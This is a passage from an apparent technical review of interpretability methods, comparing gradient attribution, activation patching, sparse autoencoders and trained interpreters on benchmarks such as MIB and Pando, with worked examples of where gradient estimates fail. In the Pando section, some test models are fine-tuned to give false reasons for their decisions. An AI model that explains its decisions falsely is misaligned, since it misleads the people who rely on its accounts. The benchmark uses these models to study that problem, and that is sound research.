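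Gradient attribution benefits less from extra compute. Attribution patching takes three passes on a pair of prompts, and after that, more compute can only add more pairs or check the results by patching. Gradient attribution is mainly a way to avoid search. The bitter lesson does favor using gradients to train interpreters, but that is different from treating a gradient as a measure of importance.

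The compute used to train an NLA can be compared with the compute needed to patch every neuron. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA for Google's Gemma 3 27B in a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. In that time, at 40% of their peak speed, those GPUs could run the model about a billion times on the 15-token John and Mary prompt, enough to patch every neuron at every position on about 50 such prompts. Patching would measure effects only for those prompts. The NLA can describe activations from any text, writing about 500 tokens per activation, but someone still has to check its descriptions.

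Perturbation could also supply the training data. An interpreter trained to predict the results of patching would have a score much closer to the one in chess, because a new experiment could test each prediction. Predicting these results is the first example on Steinhardt's list, but none of the three systems was trained to do it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest it as future work, and Karvonen and colleagues mention an earlier project that trained models to describe the effects of patching. The task may be hard. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study in which several activation-based methods, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behavior. Those interpreters weren't trained for that task, however, so the study doesn't show how well an interpreter trained for it would do.

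## How the methods score on shared benchmarks

Researchers may also prefer gradients and trained tools because they work better. The best evidence comes from a 2025 benchmark on which gradient estimates sometimes beat the exact measurements they approximate. For one model, on sentences like the John and Mary one, the best gradient method scored 0.01 and exact patching scored 0.49, where zero is perfect. If a few passes give a better answer than many thousands of real interventions, low compute and convenience may not be the main reasons researchers choose these methods.

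### How MIB scores a circuit

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has two tracks. One tests methods that find circuits, and the other tests methods that find where a network stores a particular concept. The benchmark uses GPT-2 small and three newer models, which are Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are completing sentences with the right name, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, and answering two kinds of questions, multiple-choice questions about a color stated in the prompt and school science questions. The circuit track covers the 11 combinations of model and task that made sense to study, since a model that can't do a task has no working circuit to find.

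Most methods in this track score edges, which are connections from one component's output to a later component's input. Patching an edge therefore changes what a single component receives. MIB then tests the scores in four steps.

1. It keeps the edges with the largest scores, starting with 0.1% of them.
2. It replaces the signals on all other edges with signals from a second prompt. For the name task, a third person gives the milk in the second prompt, so neither name is the right ending.
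3. It measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives.
4. It repeats this for larger circuits, up to the whole network.

The measure in step 3 is

$$f(C) = \frac{M(C) - M(\varnothing)}{M(N) - M(\varnothing)}$$

As before, M is the right answer's score minus the wrong one's. C is the circuit, N is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with every edge replaced. If M is 3 for the whole network, 0 with everything replaced and 2.4 for the circuit, then f is 0.8. The circuit-model distance (CMD) combines the results for all sizes, with k as the share of edges kept:

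$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A method whose circuits all have an f of 0.8 gets a CMD of 0.2, and so does a method whose circuits all have an f of 1.2. A circuit can have an f above 1 if it leaves out parts of the network that push toward the wrong answer. MIB's other circuit score, the circuit performance ratio, is the average of f itself, so it rewards such circuits. Both scores give equal weight to every circuit size, measured as a percentage of the network's edges. Circuits with more than half the edges therefore determine half the score, although small circuits are the useful ones as explanations.

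The table shows CMD (lower is better) for the three combinations on which Mueller and colleagues could run exact patching. The last column, where higher is better, comes from a small model with a known circuit.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
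| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Exact patching scored best on GPT-2, narrowly by CMD and more clearly by the performance ratio (2.30, against 1.85 for the best gradient method). On Qwen-2.5 it scored far behind the best method. Mueller and colleagues left out any method that needed more than a week to run, so exact patching has no score for the other eight combinations. The overall lead of gradient methods is therefore partly a result of exact patching's long running time.

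### Why exact measurements can lose

Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, which makes its scores noisier. This compromise is common. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested each of GPT-2's 32,491 edges directly, but on 200 examples instead of the 600 used for gradients, and did not try this on the roughly one million edges of larger models. On GPT-2, both direct testing and gradients showed that a circuit found on one task failed on another, while a circuit found on a mixture of the two worked for both.

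*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on 14 tasks, with the same 100 prompts for every method and up to 30 minutes per run. One of the methods, ACDC, uses patching to decide which edges to remove. Geng and colleagues cut all the circuits for a task to the same size and tested them on new prompts. For most tasks, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. Integrated gradients did better than ACDC on 12 of the 14 tasks, but ACDC did better than plain attribution patching on 11. So integrated gradients can beat patching without more examples. However, ACDC is a greedy search, unlike MIB's exact patching, which scores every edge.

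The other reason is that exact patching tests one edge at a time, while MIB replaces thousands together. Suppose that either of two heads can supply the name "Mary". Their activations a and b are both 1 on the original sentence and 0 on the second one, and

$$M = a + b - ab$$

Patching either a or b alone leaves M at 1, but patching both lowers it to 0. Exact single patches therefore give each head a score of zero, and a circuit built from these scores would omit both. This is a simple case of self-repair, the kind of compensation that backup heads provide in GPT-2.

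Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, derive a general formula for two edges that lead into the same component. If patching them changes the component's input by small amounts Δ₁ and Δ₂, the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects by about

$$\Delta_1^{\top} Q\, \Delta_2$$

where Q holds the second derivatives of M with respect to that input. In the example, both changes are −1 and the mixed second derivative is −1, so the difference is −1. That is the entire drop in M, and single patches miss all of it.

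Plain attribution patching misses it too. The gradient of M with respect to a is 1 − b, which is zero on the original sentence. Integrated gradients can find it by moving both heads at once. If a and b both equal t, the gradient is 1 − t, which averages 0.5 as t goes from 0 to 1. Each head gets half the credit, and together they account for the full drop. MIB's two versions of integrated gradients both change many activations together. One gradually moves the whole input from one prompt to the other, and the second moves a whole layer. They can therefore mispredict the effect of a single patch and still better predict the effect of changing many edges. A gradient estimate can at best match exact patching when the test is a single patch, but MIB tests changes to many edges at once.

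This probably explains only part of the Qwen-2.5 result. Plain attribution patching has the same limitation, yet it also beat exact patching on this model, scoring 0.15 against 0.49 on the names task. The learned mask is optimized over many edges at once, but it did worse than plain attribution patching on the multiple-choice task. A shortage of examples, or some other problem with exact patching on this model, must account for the rest.

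Later entries to the benchmark are consistent with both reasons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB. One team improved on integrated gradients by dropping edges whose scores changed sign between samples of prompts, so noise between examples matters even for gradient methods. Another team combined three gradient methods with a learned mask and scored 2.43 on GPT-2's performance ratio, just above the 2.39 for exact patching on the same private test set. A third team intervened on whole paths from input to output. Its CMD on the name task was 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for Qwen-2.5, so a second direct method did well on the older model but badly on the newer one.

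### Activations that the network never produces

A perturbation can also put the network into a state that it never met in training. If a researcher hides a word by replacing it with zeros, the output may change because the word mattered or because the network handles zeros strangely. Madsen and colleagues propose two conditions that an explanation has to meet to count as faithful:

- Agreement: the explanation's scores predict the effect of each intervention to within a stated tolerance.
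- Validity: the network was trained on, or explicitly prepared for, the altered states that the interventions create.

They argue that gradients fail the agreement condition because they measure sensitivity to tiny changes, while people usually want to know what happens when a word or component is removed. SAEs fail it because good reconstruction doesn't show what an entry does. Occlusion and SHAP fail the validity condition when they replace what they remove with zeros, random words or an arbitrary mask. Guide Labs trains its own models on text with masked words, so inputs with hidden words resemble their training data. The conditions therefore suit the company's product, but they are also useful for judging other methods.

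Activation patching is closer to valid than zeroing because every patched value comes from a real run, but the combination of values can still be one the network has never produced. For example, after a patch, one head may carry the information that Mary gave the milk while all the others indicate that John did.

Patching automatically meets the agreement condition for single patches, because the score is the measured effect. It fails the condition when the two backup heads are patched together, because their individual scores predict no change but M falls by 1. A circuit built from exact single-patch measurements may therefore still be inexact.

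### Testing against a known circuit

One objection to using MIB to compare interventions with gradients is that its scores themselves depend on interventions. The benchmark scores circuits by patching, with the same kind of second prompt that most of the methods used to find them. Mueller and colleagues expected this match to help, and it does. On GPT-2, attribution patching has a CMD of 0.03 when it uses the second prompt and 0.29 when it uses average activations. The match could also explain why information flow routes did so badly, since that method compares activations without intervening. But it can't explain why gradients beat exact patching, which should benefit from the match at least as much.

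The choice of second prompt also affects which circuit a method finds for a given task, as several studies cited in *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found. The paper's own method uses no second prompt. It rewords each prompt in several ways, computes gradients with respect to the model's weights, and looks for directions that the gradients share across examples, on the assumption that these reflect the task and not the wording. On GPT-2's name task, its ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the circuit earlier researchers had found by hand. Across 12 tasks, it did about as well as attribution patching or better. However, that comparison replaced components' activations with ones from altered prompts, so the evaluation still depended on second prompts.

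A known circuit allows a more independent test. InterpBench is a set of small transformers built to have known circuits. Its developers compile a short program into a transformer's weights, then train a new transformer to carry out the same computation with more natural weights. Mueller and colleagues used this approach to train a six-layer model with four heads per layer for the name task. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on average.

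Integrated gradients over activations scored highest, at 0.81. But information flow routes scored 0.71, the same as integrated gradients over inputs, which had the best overall results on the ordinary models. Attribution patching scored higher with average activations (0.78) than with the second prompt (0.73), the reverse of the GPT-2 result. Some of the large differences in CMD therefore disappear when the correct circuit is known, which supports the objection.

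The score of 0.28 for exact patching is strange because it means the ranking is largely backwards, and reversing it would give 0.72. Noise from too few examples would pull the score toward 0.5. Exact patching should also do well on this model, because the training procedure uses similar interventions to enforce the circuit. A systematic cause seems more likely than noise, perhaps in how the ranking treats edges that lower the score. Until someone finds the cause, this result from one tiny model is poor evidence against exact patching.

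Tan and colleagues used a larger collection of such models to train a neural network that predicts circuits. It takes another network's graph of components, with its activations and gradients, and estimates which edges belong to the circuit. After training on 25 cases, it reached a median AUROC of 0.946 on 16 new ones, competitive with the standard methods. This is promising, but the training requires correct circuits as examples, and Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain these for ordinary language models.

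### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues tested whether intervention-based scores can identify the better of two circuits of equal size found by the same method. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts, while the excluded edges carried signals from other prompts. They then checked the circuit's answers on 100 new prompts. On four tasks in ordinary language models, the circuit with the better faithfulness score gave worse answers in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs (random choice would give about 50%), depending on which method found the circuits.

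Most of these mistakes were small. The preferred circuit was on average one or two percentage points worse. With 100 test prompts, one point is a single prompt, so some of the reversals might disappear in a larger test. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a score based on probabilities and one based on answers can disagree without either being faulty. Their test of the answers still replaces signals outside the circuit, so the problem they are studying affects it too.

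Other results are harder to dismiss. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made circuits by editing previously published ones. The score ranked the worse circuit higher in 2,879 pairs, and in 333 of these that circuit was worse by at least five points. Among circuits found automatically, the error rate was 18.0% when patching with signals from other prompts. It rose with the usual alternatives to patching, to 27.6% with averages and 41.2% with zeros, which is not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

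Geng and colleagues attribute these errors to the replacement of signals from outside the circuit. Components inside the circuit still depend on those signals, and replacing them can hurt the better circuit more. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that the score had misranked on both sets of prompts. They restored the original signals on some of the excluded edges, using the same locations for both circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, and in 60 of those, restoring about 5% of the groups of edges was enough. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, which made success more likely, but they counted a restoration only if it also worked on the new prompts.

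These errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.01 and 0.49. The circuits Geng and colleagues compared came from the same method and often differed little, and MIB combines results from many circuit sizes. But differences of one or two hundredths in CMD shouldn't decide which method to use. By that standard, exact patching and the gradient methods tied on GPT-2.

### Finding a known concept

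In MIB's second track, researchers start with a hypothesis about what the model computes and try to find where it stores one of the steps. For a multiple-choice question, the hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the first prompt has choices A to D and the right answer is the fourth, "D". A second prompt has choices labeled E, Z, F and L, and the right answer is the third, "F". The researcher copies only the part of the activation that supposedly holds the position from the second prompt into the first. If the hypothesis and the location are right, the model now answers "C", the third letter in the first prompt. If the patch carried over the letter itself, the model answers "F". The score is the percentage of such patches that produce the predicted answer.

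The methods differ in how they divide up an activation. One uses the activation's individual numbers, which Mueller and colleagues call neurons, and another uses the entries of published SAEs. Both learn a mask to select the neurons or entries that hold the concept. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead uses gradient descent to learn directions in the activation along which patches have the predicted effects.

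DAS scored highest in almost every comparison. For the answer's position in the color questions, tested on Llama-3.1, it averaged 77% across layers, compared with 66% for neurons, 58% for SAE entries and 46% for swapping the whole activation. SAE entries averaged lower than neurons in all 16 comparisons that included both. In each model's best layer, SAE entries beat neurons in three of the 16, by one point each time. Neurons need no extra training, whereas the SAEs took a lot, so the added compute brought little benefit.

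The comparison between DAS and SAEs is less even, because DAS learned its directions from the concept being tested, while the SAEs were trained without information about which concepts would matter. The track also tests only known concepts, and people often use SAEs to find new ones. The comparison between SAEs and neurons is fairer, because the mask was trained with the same supervision in both cases.

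A low score in this track can also mean that the hypothesis is wrong. Every method did badly at finding the "carry the one" step in addition, and on Gemma-2 they did no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such step. A high score can also mislead. In the later competition, nonlinear versions of DAS raised one average on Llama-3.1 from 75% to 84%, but Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can construct a concept that the model doesn't use.

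DAS is a trained tool, but it learns from the results of patching, so it doesn't fit neatly on either side of the comparison between perturbation and trained tools.

### Predicting decisions in Pando

Both tracks of MIB evaluate explanations through interventions inside the network. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a method helps someone predict what a model will do. It uses 720 copies of Gemma-2 2B, each fine-tuned to make yes-or-no decisions according to a hidden rule. For example, one model might recommend cars that are new and cost less than a certain amount. Each rule is a randomly generated decision tree that uses one to four of the ten facts in the prompt.

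Zhong and colleagues also controlled how the models explained their decisions. A third of the models learned to give the true reason, a third to give a false reason based on irrelevant facts, and a third to give no reason. This matters because an interpretability tool adds little if the model will explain its rule when asked.

For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten of the model's decisions and the output of one tool, then proposed a rule that would explain the decisions. GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 new cases. The table gives the percentage of predictions that matched the model's decisions, with margins of error of about two percentage points.

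| Help given in addition to ten decisions | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP, a modified gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE entries | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model gave its true reasons, asking it was the best method. When it gave false reasons or none, gradient methods improved accuracy by about three to five points, while SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Gradient methods helped more with identifying which facts the rule used. In models trained to give no reasons, RelP raised the score for this from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. Predictions improved less because GPT-5.1 still had to guess the exact thresholds.

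Zhong and colleagues also examined the tools' raw scores, which removes GPT-5.1 from the comparison. Whether a fact was part of the rule explained an additional 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% for ordinary gradients, but at most about 2% for the SAE methods. The SAE scores reflected, at most, which facts were in the prompt, not which ones affected the decision.

The setting suits gradients because every rule depends on a few clearly labeled facts in the prompt, and a gradient with respect to the prompt measures sensitivity to exactly those facts. The SAEs and the dictionaries for circuit tracing came from the public Gemma Scope collection, so their training couldn't have covered the new rules. The gains from gradients are also modest. A simple program that had no access to the model's internals and knew only that the rule was a decision tree scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in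 the three groups, so knowing the form of the rule helped about as much as having the gradients.

Pando doesn't compare gradients with direct perturbation, because Zhong and colleagues included neither occlusion nor activation patching. An auditor could change one fact at a time in each of the ten prompts and see whether the decision changed. This would take only 100 more runs of a small model, but the benchmark's limit of ten decisions rules it out. That limit makes sense for testing how much a tool can extract from each decision, and RelP's lead over using no tool was largest, at about ten points, with only three decisions. But the lead shrank as the number of decisions grew, and anyone who has a model's weights can usually run it as often as they like.

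## How closely gradient estimates match real interventions

Benchmarks average over thousands of connections, so a method can score well even if many of its individual estimates are wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) gave image researchers an early warning about relying on gradients. When they replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, some of the heatmaps that supposedly explained the classifiers barely changed.

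### Heatmaps that did not depend on the model

Adebayo and colleagues randomized one of the classifiers, the photograph-recognition network Inception v3, in 17 stages from the output layer down. A heatmap that reflects what the model has learned should change as the learning disappears. The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave the same maps throughout, and so did a combination of Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM. In a second test, the team trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in each picture.

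With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages of randomization, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the prediction, soon became unrelated to the original ones. The outline remains because the method multiplies the gradient by the input, which keeps the picture visible even when the gradient is random. An edge detector produces similar images without using a model.

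Later work showed that the test is a poor way to rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain gradients and Guided Backprop passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proved that a heatmap of pure noise gets an excellent score, because it never resembles the heatmap before it. Plain gradients are noisy in deep networks, so noise inflates their scores. An accurate map should also stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no upper layers can use it, so an accurate map leaves it blank before and after randomization.

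Binder and colleagues also covered parts of each image with a blurred copy and measured how the output changed. Guided Backprop predicted these changes much better than plain gradients or integrated gradients. So a method that failed the 2018 test predicted the effects of real interventions better than one that passed it. Passing the test therefore shows only that Grad-CAM's heatmaps depend on the weights, which gives little support to the medical studies that rely on Grad-CAM.

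### A weak match that still finds circuits

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared gradient estimates with the exact effects they approximate, for the edges of a small transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions. The match was weak, with the estimates accounting for only 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27).

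The best-fit line had a slope of 0.53 because the points were scattered, so the slope doesn't support Syed and colleagues' conclusion that the gradient makes effects look twice as large as they are. The slope of an ordinary best-fit line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation here is about 0.52, so the ratio is about 1, meaning the estimates were about as spread out as the exact effects. But the worst outliers, which the team examined individually, were real overestimates. As the team moved an edge's signal gradually from one prompt's value to the other's, the score rose quickly and then more slowly, and the gradient at the start reflected only the quick rise.

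Even so, Syed and colleagues found better circuits with the estimates than with ACDC, the patching-based search, on two of three tasks. The estimates recovered more of the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, for the same number of false alarms. On the third task, one version of ACDC did better.

Both results can be true because finding a circuit requires only separating the edges that matter from those that don't. Suppose five edges have true effects of 1, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and the gradient estimates are 0.5, 2, 0, 0 and 0. The R² is only 0.23, and the top two edges are in the wrong order, but a researcher who keeps the two highest scores gets the right circuit. The estimates are also judged against different standards, single patches for the R² and circuits drawn by people, who make mistakes too, for the circuit test. ACDC isn't equivalent to exact patching either, because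 each edge it removes changes the network in which it tests the next one.

Gradient estimates fail completely with KL divergence, a common measure of how far the patched model's predictions have moved from the original ones. KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, before any patch, so its gradient there is zero, which makes every estimate zero. Syed and colleagues used differences between answers' scores instead.

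### How saturation hides an effect

The simplest way for a gradient to miss a large effect is saturation, where the output has levelled off. For example, suppose an output is the sigmoid of a single activation, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which rises from 0 to 1. If patching moves the activation from 6 to 0, the output falls from 0.998 to 0.5. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the change is −6 × 0.0025, or about −0.015, which is 34 times too small.

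Adding the next term of the Taylor series, half the curvature times the square of the change, helps only a little. The curvature at 6 is about −0.0025, so this term is ½ × (−0.0025) × 36, or about −0.044. The total is still only −0.059, because the curvature at 6 gives almost no information about the steep part of the curve near 0. Dividing the path into steps and recomputing the slope and curvature at the start of each one works better.

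| Estimate of the change from 6 to 0 | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient only | −0.015 |
| Gradient and curvature, one step | −0.059 |
| Gradient and curvature, two steps | −0.338 |
| Gradient and curvature, three steps | −0.449 |
| Gradient and curvature, six steps | −0.492 |
| True change | −0.498 |

The reverse patch, from 0 to 6, gives the opposite error. The slope at 0 is 0.25, so the estimate is 1.5, three times the true change. Syed and colleagues saw this pattern in their outliers.

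### The two failures that AtP* repairs

Saturation is common in attention heads. A head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position it can attend to, and the match between query and key determines how much attention each position gets. If a patch changes only one key, the attention to that key's position is exactly a sigmoid of the match. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low, often ones whose patches changed the attention substantially.

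Their repair recomputes the attention exactly with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. If M rises by 2 for each unit of attention in the sigmoid example, the ordinary estimate is 2 × (−0.015), or −0.03, and the repaired one is 2 × (−0.498), or about −1. Applying the repair to all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

The other failure occurs when effects cancel. A neuron can raise M directly and lower it indirectly through a later layer. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the total is 0.1. If the gradient estimates the direct effect correctly but estimates the indirect effect as −1, its error on the indirect effect is only 11%, but the estimated total is zero and the neuron drops out of the ranking.

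To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, estimate the effect each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. In a 12-layer model, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1, and the other estimates stay at zero. After a small adjustment for the neuron's own layer, the score is 1/11, or about 0.09, which returns the neuron to the ranking.

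The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. Of the three neurons whose ranks improved most, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. Cancellation varies from prompt to prompt, so averaging over many prompts removes much of it. For neurons, Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend plain attribution patching when there are many prompts and both repairs when there is only one prompt pair. They tested the accuracy of the ranking but not of the estimated effect sizes.

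### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, take a more general approach that uses the curvature of the whole network. Write δ for the change that the patch makes to an activation. The true effect is

$$\Delta = \nabla M\cdot\delta \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta \;+\; \Phi(\delta)$$

The first term is the attribution patching estimate. H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation, so the middle term is the curvature correction from the sigmoid example, extended to activations with many components. Φ is the remainder, which for small patches shrinks with the cube of the patch's size.

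H measures the curvature of everything between the component and the output. Zhang and Wang compared it with the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, which is much easier to compute. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction. Most of the error therefore arises later in the network, so correcting only the step after the component, as AtP* does for attention, can leave much of it. On attention heads in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, typical error fell from 4.4% to 2.9% with Zhang and Wang's reimplementation of AtP*, and to 1.0% with the full correction.

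H is far too large to compute in full, but the correction needs only the product Hδ. One backward pass gives the gradient, and a second backward pass through the dot product of that gradient with δ gives Hδ. For large patches, a multi-step version divides the path into K steps, as in the table above. Under the smoothness assumption, the maximum remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

The next table gives the error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The names task is the John and Mary one. In the factual task, the patch comes from a prompt with one word replaced at random.

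| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, names | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

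The error depends more on the task than on model size. With five steps, the correction worked well for names in three of the four models. With one step, it made the estimates for Pythia much worse, because the patches were too large for a single step. The correction helped little on factual questions.

The errors on the factual task may not all come from the gradients. Zhang and Wang also tried integrated gradients, moving one head at a time. As the steps get smaller, this must approach the exact effect of patching that head. But on the factual task in Gemma 2 2B, ten steps left an error of 40.6%, almost the same as the five-step correction. On the names task in Pythia, the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. When two methods reach nearly the same error and more steps don't reduce it, the most likely cause is numerical error or a mismatch between the effect the gradients estimated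 and the effect patching measured. The table may therefore make gradient estimates look less accurate than they are.

With equal compute, integrated gradients and the multi-step correction tied on seven of nine tasks, and the correction won the other two. They are so close because most of the benefit comes from taking several steps. In the sigmoid example, averaging plain gradients at the midpoints of six steps gives −0.498, which is correct to three decimal places, without any second derivatives. The second-order method's advantage is speed on larger models. For these, Zhang and Wang put integrated gradients at about 25 GPU-days per task and the one-step correction at 2 to 29 GPU-hours.

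Part of that speed comes from computing one product for all the heads at once and reading off each head's share. But each share includes the head's interactions with the others. With two backup heads, this shortcut gives each head −0.5, although patching either one alone changes nothing. The shares may be useful for predicting what happens when many heads change together, but they no longer estimate the effect of a single patch.

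### Screen, flag and fix

Zhang and Wang use the correction to warn of bad estimates as well. Their reliability score is the size of the correction relative to the original estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M\cdot\delta|}$$

Their procedure has three steps.

1. Screen every component with attribution patching.
2. Flag those whose score is above a threshold, usually between 0.1 and 0.3.
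3. Fix the flagged estimates by adding the second-order correction.

In GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4 detects repeated words. Its true effect on the names task is 0.77, the seventh largest of 144 heads, but attribution patching estimates it at 0.17, which ranks it 27th. The procedure flags the head because its reliability score is 1.3, and the correction raises the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th.

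The score tends to flag too many estimates rather than too few. On Pythia 410M, Zhang and Wang counted an estimate as bad if it was off by more than 50%. With a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. In a set of 1,000 components, that means 400 flags, of which 144 are correct, and about 18 bad estimates among the 600 unflagged components. These proportions are good for a search, since a false alarm adds only a little work. The score was much more accurate when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects, where even a tiny error is large relative to the effect.

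However, the score can be 0 even when the estimate is bad. In the sigmoid example, the patch from 6 to 0 scores 3, which correctly signals a bad estimate. But the patch from 0 to 6 scores 0 because the curvature at 0 is exactly zero, although the estimate is three times too large.

Zhang and Wang report that fixing only the flagged components achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. But computing the score requires the one-step correction, so a researcher who has scored every component already has every one-step correction. Flagging saves compute only if the fix takes more compute than the score, as the multi-step correction and real patching do.

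### Using a few real patches to correct the rest

The alternative is to measure some of the errors directly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a given prompt, the errors for many neurons have the same sign. Their method is limited to 256 real patches per layer. It uses a few dozen on a sample of neurons with both high and low estimates, then adds the sample's median error to every estimate it hasn't checked. It uses the remaining patches on the neurons with the highest estimates.

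Compared with using the same computing time only on the highest estimates, the correction reduced the average error by 17% to 26% in Gemma 2 9B and by 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B, where the budget covered about 1% of the neurons in a layer. The sample has to be representative, because the correction made the errors larger in eight of nine settings when the team calculated the median from the neurons with the highest estimates.

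Errors in gradient estimates can also recur across prompts, so measurements on some prompts can correct a component's average effect on others. This correction reduced the error in the averages by 75% to 79% on factual questions but raised it by 52% for names in one Qwen model. A correction learned on one set of prompts therefore needs testing on others before anyone relies on it.

### What a gradient score supports

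Gradient scores are good enough for choosing which components to patch if the list of candidates is long, but very short lists are much less reliable. In Gemma 2 9B, patching the roughly 250 highest-scoring neurons in a layer of 14,336 found nearly all of the true top ten. On GPT-2's names task, the 20 highest-scoring heads included 19 of the true top 20. On factual questions in three other models, the five highest-scoring heads included, on average, fewer than half of the true top five.

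Attribution patching ranks heads only roughly correctly. In Zhang and Wang's tests, its rank correlation with exact patching ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, which means it put 68% to 86% of pairs of heads in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The one-step correction barely changed these figures, although it moved some important heads into the shortlist. Researchers therefore need to patch both heads to show that one matters more than the other, unless their scores are far apart.

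Researchers also can't assume that a match on one model will hold on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compared gradient estimates with real patching on models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It patched the output of whole layers, where both Nanda and Kramár et al. expected gradients to do badly. The estimates closely tracked real patching in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5. Researchers can check which case applies to their model by patching a random sample of components, including some with low scores. If none of 100 randomly chosen low-scoring components matters, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all the low-scoring components do, though that could still be about 60 in a group of 2,000.

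A gradient score alone doesn't support a causal claim, because computing it involves no intervention. Patching a component provides causal evidence, but only about that component and that patch. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that networks often have several routes to the same behavior, so incompatible circuits can pass the same causal tests. Circuit discovery and other causal methods have also produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper recommends repeating the whole analysis on a randomized copy of the network and treating a result as a discovery only if the trained network gives a clearly stronger one. Adebayo and colleagues used a similar test on heatmaps, and researchers who patch have as much reason to run it as those who use gradients.

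## Whether sparse autoencoders find features the model uses

Randomized controls have also raised doubts about SAEs. On the usual tests, an SAE with some parts frozen at random values can score almost as well as a fully trained one. This result could discredit either SAEs or the tests, depending on what the training is meant to find.

### Why SAEs attracted so much work

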